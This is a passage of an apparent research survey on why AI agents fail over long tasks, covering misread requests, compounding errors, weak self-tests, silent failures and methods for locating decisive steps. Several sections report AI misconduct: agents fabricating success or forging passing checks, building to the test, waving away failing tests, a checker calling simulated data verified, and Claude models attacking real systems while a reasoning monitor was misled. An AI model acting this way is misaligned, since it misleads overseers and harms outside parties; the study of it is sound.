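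Other recent results differ widely by model and setting. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools during a conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. This decline is much smaller, but the follow-ups were different tasks from the opening requests, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of early assumptions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

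Training can also close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained models to hold back an answer until they had enough information. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions given in pieces. It therefore seems that developers can make models less likely to get lost after an early guess, at least when the user eventually supplies all the information.

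### Past errors in the context

A wrong reading can mislead an agent because later steps use it as a premise. Past errors can also make the model more likely to produce new ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls self-conditioning.

The usual simple model of a long task assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ, and the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

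H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p really stays the same.

They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D(kₜ),

where kₜ is the word and D(kₜ) its number. The task needs no planning, and the dictionary stays in view throughout. The researchers scored only the update. If the total should have been 40 but the model had 50, and it correctly added 7 to get 57, that turn counted as correct. A wrong total carried forward therefore cost the model nothing by itself.

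In one experiment, researchers separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by replacing a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. But even these models became less accurate as the researchers added errors.

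When the Qwen3 models had thinking switched on, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier history reduced the effect of earlier wrong answers. Telling these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

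Thinking models can still be misled by an early misreading. A thinking model can ignore its old totals because it still has the dictionary and the words to work from, but at step 30 the sales agent is working on its own plan and query, so it can't set them aside. Rereading the director's request might not help either, since "third quarter" fits both readings.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in earlier turns can steer models into mistakes on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. The effect varied considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still tended to do well on the same problems with the wrong answers in context as without them.

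### When every later step is correct

An experiment in Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) resembles an early misreading more closely. Qwen3-8B, a small model with thinking switched off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's past answers, around step 100, so that the count was 10 too high.

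In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, though it still added 1 each time as it should. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps in all 20 runs.

The model's skill at counting kept the error in place. The reminder worked because it came from outside the model's own record and contained the exact answer. A real agent rarely gets such a reminder. If the sales agent's software repeated the director's request before every step, the request would still be ambiguous.

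The count existed only in the text of the conversation. Agents also change files and databases, where an error can remain after the conversation history is corrected. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines this case using 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly schedule. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over from those states. The researchers edited the record that the models received, left the grid unchanged, and measured the share of the next few values that the models got right.

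| What the model received | Share right |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| A record altered to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

The models did worse with the altered record than with the original, even though the altered record contained the correct value. This is probably because it marked the job as done while the grid still held the wrong value. A clean history and a visible correct value, which seemed to work in the simpler experiments, can therefore fail once an error has changed something outside the text. In the sales report, deleting the line about July from the plan would help little if the saved query still split the sales at 1 July.

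The errors in these experiments were wrong values, which have an exact correction. None of the researchers planted a misread request, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would recover from one.

### Error rates from one step to the next

Rahman and colleagues labeled each step in real runs as correct or incorrect and measured how often errors followed each kind of step. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software repair, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

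Those ratios suggest that an early error ruins everything after it, but the same figures imply that runs of wrong steps are short. Take 1,000 wrong steps in software repair. About 404 of them lead to another wrong step, and the other 596 lead to a correct one, which ends the burst. The 1,000 wrong steps therefore form about 596 bursts, with an average length of 1.7 steps. In general, if p is the chance that a wrong step leads to another, the average burst has

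1 / (1 − p)

steps. For terminal tasks, this gives 1 / (1 − 0.581), or about 2.4.

The calculation leaves out bursts that the end of a run cuts short. It also gives only an average, so there could be a few long bursts among many single errors. Even so, the result suggests that step labels do not capture lasting misreadings. In the sales report, 36 of the 40 steps depend on the wrong dates. If annotators marked all of those steps as wrong, even a modest number of such runs would raise the average well above 2.

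Rahman and colleagues label a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. An annotator who knew the company's calendar might label the plan at step 2 as an error and every later step as correct, because each follows sensibly from the plan. The run would then contribute a single error burst, one step long.

This rule is reasonable for finding the step where a run went wrong, because it doesn't count each consequence as a new error. But a low rate of wrong steps can't show that an agent has recovered, because later steps can be labeled "correct" while the agent is still working on the wrong quarter.

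Rahman and colleagues also had language models classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so later mistakes were more often consequences of earlier ones. About 69% of reasoning mistakes were new, compared with only 35% of faulty actions, because invalid commands and repeated actions usually followed from an error several steps earlier.

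The trend fits the idea that early errors build up, although the two models that sorted the mistakes agreed only moderately well on which were new (a kappa of 0.64). The count includes only steps that annotators had already marked as wrong, so an inherited mistake might be a command that fails because an earlier step put a file in the wrong place, but a polished chart of the wrong months would not be included.

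The ratios of 11 and 14 also exaggerate how much one error causes the next, because they pool easy runs with hard ones. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of equal length, and no step influences the next. In 95 easy runs, each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. In the other 5, which are hard, the chance is 50%.

A wrong step is now a sign that the run is probably a hard one. Pooling all the steps, the chance of an error after a wrong step is

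(0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.5²) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 29%.

The chance after a correct step is

(0.95 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 3.3%.

An error looks nine times more likely after another error, even though no error causes another. Real errors surely do have consequences, as one did in the sudo run, but the pooled ratio can't separate those consequences from the effect of task difficulty. The experiments with altered histories can separate them, because they compare the same model at the same point with and without the error.

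## Why the work looks right while the run is failing

By step 40, the parts of the sales report all agree with each other, but only because they all take their dates from the agent's plan. They would agree whatever dates the agent had written there.

### Tests that share the agent's reading

How much a passed test should count depends on how often the test would also pass if the reading were wrong. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

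odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right reading) / P(pass | wrong reading).

Suppose agents read requests like the director's correctly four times in five, odds of 4 to 1. The sales agent's tests are equally likely to pass under either reading, so passing them leaves the odds at 4 to 1, however many the agent adds. Now suppose the finance department supplies one number, the company's total sales for the third quarter. If a correct report would match it 95% of the time and a report on the wrong months 5% of the time, a match is 19 times as likely with a correct report. A match therefore raises the odds that the agent read the request correctly to 76 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

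A self-review has the same weakness if the agent only compares the charts, tables and summary with one another.

The ratio for real agents seems to be close to 1. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, and the agents never learned the results. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of the stages that failed them, a ratio of 1.1.

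The result of the previous stage was far more informative, as these figures for later stages show.

| Hidden tests at the previous stage | Share of all next stages that passed | Share that passed when the agent's own tests did |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The ratio may be low partly because agents write code and tests together. When a test fails, the agent can change either the code or the test, and either change makes the two agree. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of test-driven coding, found that most failed solutions passed the agent's own tests but not the held-out ones. It describes code and tests that develop together until they are consistent with each other but incomplete.

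An agent can write weak tests without having misread anything. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from a specification. On average, a correct program passed 88% of their tests, but even the best agent's tests caught only 55% of planted faults. There were too few tests to cover the ways a program could go wrong.

Asking another model for a review may not help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models reviewed 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong, and gave the right verdict 53% of the time. Seven models accepted most of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code. Most of these reviews were of another model's work, so a model's bias toward its own reading can't fully explain the errors.

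### How often agents notice

A silent failure is a failed run whose last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software repair and terminal tasks were silent. The sales report run would count as one, because its last step is a summary that follows correctly from the tables.

The 84% figure is partly a product of the labelling rule, which counts every step as correct, including the last, in the roughly 43% of failed runs that have no single marked mistake. The remaining 41 or so percentage points come from runs that did contain a marked mistake, so about 70% of those runs ended on a correct-looking step. The last step is clearly a poor place to look for trouble, but someone who reads the whole run carefully might still find some.

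Agents rarely find an early misreading themselves. In 38.5% of runs with a marked first mistake, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When an agent did acknowledge it, an error message had usually come first. With nothing visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models made these judgements by reading the agents' reasoning, and the figures cover mistakes of every kind. The one-in-seven rate is more relevant to a misread request, which produces no error message. Even that rate may be too high, since some of the mistakes that agents caught unprompted were probably slips that are easy to spot on a second look.

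Newer agents don't seem to be much better at catching earlier errors. In the ten-agent study by Wang, Wu and colleagues, agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair.

### Seventeen steps in the wrong directory

The website run that Zhao and colleagues recorded shows how long an agent can work on a false belief without seeing an error. After its command failed at step 2, GPT-5 was still in /app, a folder outside the repository (the folder that the version-control program Git tracks).

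At step 6, the lock-in step, the agent ran Git commands to check the current branch and create a new one. Again the commands returned nothing, and the agent continued as though they had worked. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the site's pages, and all 16 steps succeeded because a web page can be saved in any folder. Git returned an error only when the agent tried to add the pages to the repository, 17 steps after lock-in.

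The agent could have exposed the error at any point by printing the name of its current folder. It had no obvious reason to do so, because each page it wrote was fine on its own. The error surfaced at the first step whose failure produced a message.

The sales report has no step like that. The company's database contains sales for both July and October, so nothing the agent does with it will fail because the director meant different months. The first visible sign of the misreading would be the director's reply.

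### Environments that expose errors

Some environments expose errors much sooner than others. Rahman and colleagues compared software repair with terminal tasks, which they call computer use.

| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs that ended on a correct-looking step | 70.7% | 87.6% |

When reasoning through software repairs, the agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, yet most of those runs still succeeded. According to the researchers, a failing test or an error report reveals what the agent missed, and a passing test then confirms the fix. In terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it.

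In each kind of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't differed by no more than two percentage points. Pooling the two kinds of task makes it look as if agents that noticed recovered less often, but only because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare anyway.

Feedback is a plausible explanation for the contrast, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Nobody ran the same tasks with and without feedback, so the terminal tasks may just have been harder to rescue. The researchers call these results directional.

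The high recovery rate in software repair probably doesn't extend to misread requests, because a project's existing tests check what the program did before the request. The developer who asked for "pagination" and got endless scrolling could have seen every old test pass.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Even when the environment supplies evidence of an error, agents often fail to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those 68, the evidence was already available when the error first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), they did not: no agent mentioned the evidence in 41, and an agent acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated"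 but still reported the gyms as verified.

Some other checking agents reached the same wrong answer from the same inputs, while others received a garbled version of the task and confirmed a solution to that. The second group is the closest to a misreading. Their checks may have been sound for the task they received.

The 88% covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. If an agent had used the evidence and recovered, its run would have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The language model that annotated the runs also had the information that each one had failed, and contradictions are easier to see in hindsight.

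Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. A successful run never reaches that point, so its agent has the whole run in which to respond. In the failed runs, the median first sign of error came later than the median point at which recovery became impossible.

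Agents also explain away failing tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it, but it had run the same test on the original code to check in only 23 of those. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

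In the sales report example, the contradicting evidence might be last quarter's report, which is in the same folder and has the heading "Q2, May to July". An agent could overlook it or decide that it was a draft.

### Models told that they were offline

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes a much more serious case of discounted evidence. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The models had not misread the instructions, so the initial error was a false belief about the environment that came from the instructions themselves.

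Anthropic looked most closely at a run by Claude Mythos 5. It showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way in its reasoning. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. When real outside systems responded to its actions, the model described the responses as scripted parts of the exercise.

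In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and instead attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. When the researchers edited the record to add stronger signs of a real network, Claude Mythos 5 more often wrote that its surroundings might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. It mostly stopped only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. The false premise therefore probably does not explain why the run continued, although it does explain how it started.

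Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its work can adopt the agent's premise too.

### Fabricated success

An agent that cannot make its work pass may fake the result. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases the faking began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. This suggests that fabrication is usually a response to a failure that has already happened. The timing is less precise than it seems, though, because annotators may have placed lock-in at the step where they saw the faking begin.

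Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. The agents did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check would catch it.

Nothing in the misread sales report is faked. The agent never met a failing check that could have led it to fake one.

### Where the expected results come from

A thorough set of tests can still miss a misreading. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, tested every acceptance criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Faulty logic or a misread specification, which the study counts together, caused 54.4% of these failures. The researchers also looked at the first failed expectation in a sample of 60 such stages. The specification stated the correct behaviour outright in 34 and implied it in another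 12. The agents had tested the right requirements against the wrong expected results, much as the sales agent does when it checks that the third quarter contains three full months.

Tests written by somebody else are not enough if they cover less than the request. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library and could use its tests as they worked. They passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and left the library unused or missing. To catch a misreading, the expected results have to come from a source that reflects what the user wanted, such as the finance department's total or a sentence from the director about which months to use.

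Jochen Lillich's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (Monospace Mentor, August 2026) shows how convincing the wrong work can be. Lillich, a developer, had connected a side project to the streaming site Twitch. His coding agent proposed making the connection more resilient, and he approved the plan without understanding it. The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent's review found too many flaws to salvage it. Lillich told the coding agent to split the job into smaller pieces and try again.

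The second attempt looked like a success. It produced a lot of new code, with tests, for almost every possible situation, including one in which Twitch issued an access token and the application failed to store it. Lillich then asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough in everyday use to justify maintaining it. The answer was no, and he had lost a day on the work.

This is one person's anecdote, and only loosely a misreading. The agent wrote the plan and Lillich approved it, so the mistake was about what a simple website needed rather than what his words meant. But the earlier review had treated the flaws as a problem with the code, and the tests could show only that the code worked. Neither checked whether the project needed the code, which Lillich could have asked before he approved the plan.

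## Locating the step where a run went wrong

Anyone repairing a failed run has to decide how far back to go. One method is to read the record and mark the first step that looks wrong. Another is to restart the agent from many points in the run and see where its chance of success falls. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used both methods on the same failed runs, and the two rarely picked the same step.

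### Marking the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE, a collection of annotated runs, to test how well language models find mistakes in a run by reading it. It contains 600 runs of software repair, 721 of terminal tasks and 102 of biological data analysis. Annotators marked a first mistake in 885 of the 1,423 runs.

As in the earlier figures from this study, a step counts as a mistake only if the agent committed to something, rather than just looking something up, and was wrong on the evidence it had. The step must also have led the agent away from any path that could still solve the task, which is hard to judge from a record of the run. In 343 of the 2,518 runs in the study's larger set, the agent solved the task despite a marked mistake.

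Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third tried to settle their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77) and on which step had the first one (0.73). The researchers discarded the few runs that the third person could not settle, so the hardest cases are missing.

Six judges, all of them large general-purpose models, then read the failed runs and tried to name the same step.

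| Judge | Software repair: exact step | Software repair: within 3 steps | Terminal tasks: exact step | Terminal tasks: within 3 steps | Biology: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
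| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |

No judge found the exact step in even a third of the software or terminal runs. The judges did better on the biology runs, which are much shorter.

The best judges scored barely higher than one that flagged every run would on the seemingly easier task of judging only whether a run contains a mistake. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right, were 70% for software repair and 88% for terminal tasks. Flagging every run would score 68% and 86%, because so many of the runs are flawed. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed software runs and about 55% of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the flawed runs and 17% of the sound ones.

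### Long runs and extra evidence

Models make fewer errors when judging shorter runs, but they still have trouble finding the first mistake. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Average run length ranged from about 3 to 16 steps, depending on the task and whether the agent succeeded. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. Almost every model did worse on hard research questions than on simpler ones.

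Barke and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used GPT-5 to find the first failure from which an agent did not recover. It chose the right step in 80% of the cloud-incident runs (median 3 steps), 33% of the Magentic-One runs (median 33 steps) and about 30% of the shop runs (median 36 steps). Some of the gap exists because short runs have fewer steps to choose from, so a random guess in a three-step run is right a third of the time.

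The AgentRx system writes rules from the definitions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the run so far, then gives the judge a list of the steps that broke them. In the shop runs, this list raised the judge's accuracy from 30% to 43%. In the Magentic-One runs, the list and a checklist of possible causes barely changed the share of exact answers, but they reduced the average miss from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

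The evidence can also point to a consequence of the original error instead of the error itself. In one run, the agent in charge wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. AgentRx flagged step 51, where a safety filter had blocked the agent, and the judge identified the filter as the cause of the failure.

Misread requests were especially hard to recognise. Six of the shop runs failed because the agent misread the user's goal or constraints, and the judge assessed each run three times. With only the checklist, it named the right cause in 1 of 18 attempts. Adding the list of broken rules raised this to 11. With or without the list, the judge never identified the cause of the 13 failures in which the agent lacked information. These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover only the cause of each failure, not the step where it occurred.

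### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model for this task. The model, Scout, has 4 billion parameters and is far smaller than the six judges. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels for each run and had it write an explanation for every step. They kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels, and first trained Scout to imitate them. Scout then wrote its own analyses of the training runs, and the researchers rewarded the accurate ones.

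Most steps in a long run are correct, so a simple reward can teach a model to approve everything. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose a run has 20 correct steps and 4 incorrect ones. A model that approves all 24 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so the average of the two would give it 0.5 for finding nothing. The researchers multiplied them instead. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is

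r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × g,

where g is 1 if Scout correctly decides that the run contains a mistake and 0 if not. Approving every step now earns nothing. Clearing 18 of the 20 correct steps and catching 3 of the 4 incorrect ones earns 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3, or about 0.77. For a run without mistakes, Scout gets the 0.7 only if it approves every step.

The formula doesn't give the first mistake extra weight, so Scout could score that 0.77 by catching the last three errors and missing the one that led to them.

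The researchers tested Scout on 258 software and terminal runs it had not been trained on. They report that it was better than much larger models at finding the first mistake, both in these runs and in biology, a field its training data did not cover. The paper's text gives no accuracy figures for Scout on this task, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A model trained on these labels also learns any systematic error in where people place them.

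### Restarting the agent from its own steps

Shen and colleagues checked such labels against something other than a reader's opinion. Let h_t be the history of a run after t steps, meaning the task and every action and result so far. The prefix value is

V(h_t) = Pr(success | the agent resumes from h_t with its remaining steps).

Researchers can estimate V(h_t), the agent's chance of success after step t, by restoring the files as they stood at that point, resuming the agent many times and counting how often it succeeds. The agent's choices vary between attempts, so a run that failed once may succeed when resumed from the same point. V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, V(h_0), and is 0 at the end of a failed run.

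The drop at step t, and its share of the whole loss, are

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) and ρ_t = Δ_t / V(h_0).

Here is an invented example in which a coding agent solves a task half the time but fails in this run.

| Step | What the agent does | V after the step | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | |
| 1 | Reproduces the bug | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Lists the project's files | 0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
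| 3 | Opens the wrong file, thinking the fault is there | 0.15 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 4 | Reads a comment that mentions the right file | 0.20 | −0.05 | −10% |
| 5 | Rewrites a function in the wrong file | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 6 | Submits the change | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 100% |

The shares in a failed run add up to 100% because the drops add up to V(h_0). A negative share marks a partial recovery. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step, which here is step 3. This step is found by measurement, whereas annotators judged which errors were decisive in earlier sections. Someone reading the record might well choose step 5, because the agent damages the code there.

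The point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays near zero for the rest of the run. A value counts as near zero if the upper end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval is at most 0.15. If the agent fails all 24 times from a step, the upper end is 0.10 and the step qualifies. With a single success, the upper end is 0.19 and the step doesn't qualify. In the example, the point of no return is step 5.

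### Forty-seven failed runs

Shen and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software-repair tasks eight times each. They chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that it had solved between two and six times. A task that the agent always fails offers no chance of success for a mistake to reduce, and one that it nearly always solves produces few failures to study.

The researchers repeated each chosen run's recorded commands on a fresh copy of the system and checked that the outputs and files matched. About a quarter of the runs did not match, usually because a command printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. For the 47 failed runs that remained, the researchers resumed the agent 15,576 times, or about 331 times per run. They first resumed from every fifth or tenth step, then added attempts where the value seemed to fall.

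The decisive step came early, a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the largest loss usually happened while the agent was still looking around. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps later.

About 81% of the decisive steps were reads, such as opening a file or searching for a name. But reads made up 75% of all steps, so a read was only slightly more likely than the average step to be decisive. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits.

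Four OpenAI models then judged the same runs, using the instructions Rahman and colleagues had written for judges. They marked a mistake 162 times and returned "no mistake" 26 times. Of the marks, 67 came before the largest drop, 7 fell on it and 88 came after it. Nearly half of those 88 were also past the point of no return.

The researchers also measured the value just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. It did not fall at 64 of them (67%), and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4.

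The judges also often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but they also found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs in the set. When o3 judged 20 runs three times each, it gave the same answer all three times for only 5.

A person and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a subset of the runs under conditions designed for human annotators. They rarely marked a mistake in a successful run, and they chose the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. Their caution about successful runs did not help either of them find the drop in value. The researchers could check 10 of the person's marked steps and 12 of Claude's, and the value did not fall at 5 of the person's or 9 of Claude's.

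### Why readers and restarts disagree

One run involved a bug in the spacing of figures drawn by Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5 the agent was reading the right part of the code, and it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts from there. At step 6 it decided another part must handle the spacing and went searching for it. From then on, all 32 attempts failed. Three of the judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

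A reader will see little wrong with a search command, and the mistake becomes visible only once the agent explains its theory or edits the code. A reader who marks the edit has found a real mistake, but by then the agent may already be so likely to continue down the wrong path that the edit doesn't lower prefix value. Prefix value compares each step with what this agent would usually do next, so it drops when a mistake becomes predictable, which may be well before the agent makes it.

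The labelling rule adds to the difference because it excludes steps where the agent only reads. A reader could still mark the thought accompanying a search, but 31% of the judges' marks fell on edits.

This explanation does not cover the 67 marks that came before the largest drop. Many of these were on steps that looked wrong but did no harm. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were especially prone to marking such steps.

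The measured step is also inexact. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the finished curves, it found the same decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. A reader's failure to pick the measured step is therefore weak evidence that they misread the run.

The direct check at marked steps is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the largest drop was. It can still miss small losses. With 16 attempts on each side of a step, a real fall in the success rate from 0.40 to 0.30 would show no fall about a third of the time. Many other marks came so late that the agent's chance of success was already almost zero.

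The best two judges still did better than chance. The steps they chose, together with the steps on either side, covered 16% of the lost value on average, compared with 4% for a random step. That is too little to show reliably where to restart an agent, and in the researchers' estimates, restarting at the step a judge chose did not help.

### Sudden and gradual failure

Some runs may have no single step where they went wrong. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the drop in the agent's chance of success, after smoothing out temporary rises, and an erosion if no step does. They counted 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In one erosion, the agent's chance of success fell from 6 in 8 to almost zero over about twenty steps as it pursued a wrong idea about a mathematical function.

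A few of the erosions may really be cliffs. In tests on simulated curves, the procedure mistook up to a fifth of cliffs for erosions and almost never made the opposite error. Later restarts also had fewer steps left, which can make a curve appear to decline gradually. But 17 of the 29 runs in which the original agent finished before the step limit were still erosions, so gradual loss seems common in these tasks.

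Rahman and colleagues found no decisive mistake in 43% of failed runs (50% in software repair and 28% in biology). These failures look gradual, and Rahman and colleagues describe them that way, but an annotator can also leave a run unmarked because the record doesn't show the mistake. The human reader in the restart experiment found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs, and 2 of those 7 were cliffs. An annotator who did not know the company's financial year would also miss the mistake in the run with the misread sales report.

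The opposite labelling rule, used by Fan and colleagues, counts every step that depends on an uncorrected error as wrong, which can make a sudden failure look gradual. Under that rule, an annotator who knew the calendar would mark 36 of the sales agent's 40 steps as wrong. The researchers found that 32% to 65% of steps in failed runs were wrong, depending on the task, and concluded that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes. But one early mistake with many consequences would produce the same figures.

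### Applying restarts to a misread request

Restarts could locate some misreadings better than a reader can. Suppose the sales agent, restarted 10 times from the director's original request, chose fiscal quarters in 3 attempts and produced a correct report only in those 3. Its prefix value at the start would be 0.3. If every restart failed once the agent had written the wrong dates into its plan at step 2, the value would fall to 0 there, and that step would account for the whole loss. This would work without anyone spotting the bad line, as long as the final check contained the right answer.

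If the agent chose calendar quarters every time, its value would be 0 from the start and there would be no drop to find. Shen and colleagues left out tasks like this, including 28 that the agent never solved. Their curves therefore cover only mistakes that the agent makes on some attempts, so they cannot show a misreading that it makes every time.

Three of the four runs described closely involve a wrong diagnosis of a software fault. In the fourth, the largest drop came when a script that the agent had written to investigate the problem produced an error. The wrong diagnoses are closer to false beliefs about the environment than to misread requests, so the 28% figure doesn't show when misreadings happen. Results were similar in 60 failed runs by a smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, where the decisive step came at a median of 27% and 40 of the failures were erosions. Both agents belong to the same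 model family and used the same harness and software tasks. The four main judges all came from OpenAI, and only one person labelled the runs. The method also needs an environment that researchers can restore exactly, so it can't be used once an agent has emailed a customer.

*REFLECT* describes a way to combine reading with restarts. A model reads the run, identifies a possible error, and replays the run with a correction. If the replay succeeds, that supports the diagnosis. This method could expose even a misreading that the agent makes every time, since changing the sales agent's plan to August–October would turn a certain failure into a likely success. But the model would first have to suspect that the quarter is wrong, and nothing in the agent's record suggests that.

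## How quickly a clarification loses its value

The sales director could correct the sales agent at any step with one sentence, such as "I mean our financial quarters", but the later it came, the more work the agent would have to redo. Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of such a clarification falls during a run by leaving a fact out of an agent's instructions and supplying it at a chosen time.

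### Four kinds of missing information

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had already created the incomplete instructions in *LHAW*. They had a language model pick out facts in complete task descriptions and delete one or two from each description. They sorted the facts into the four kinds introduced earlier.

| Missing fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary", without saying of what or for whom |
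| Constraint | "List top customers", without saying how to rank them |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset", without saying where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team", without naming the team |

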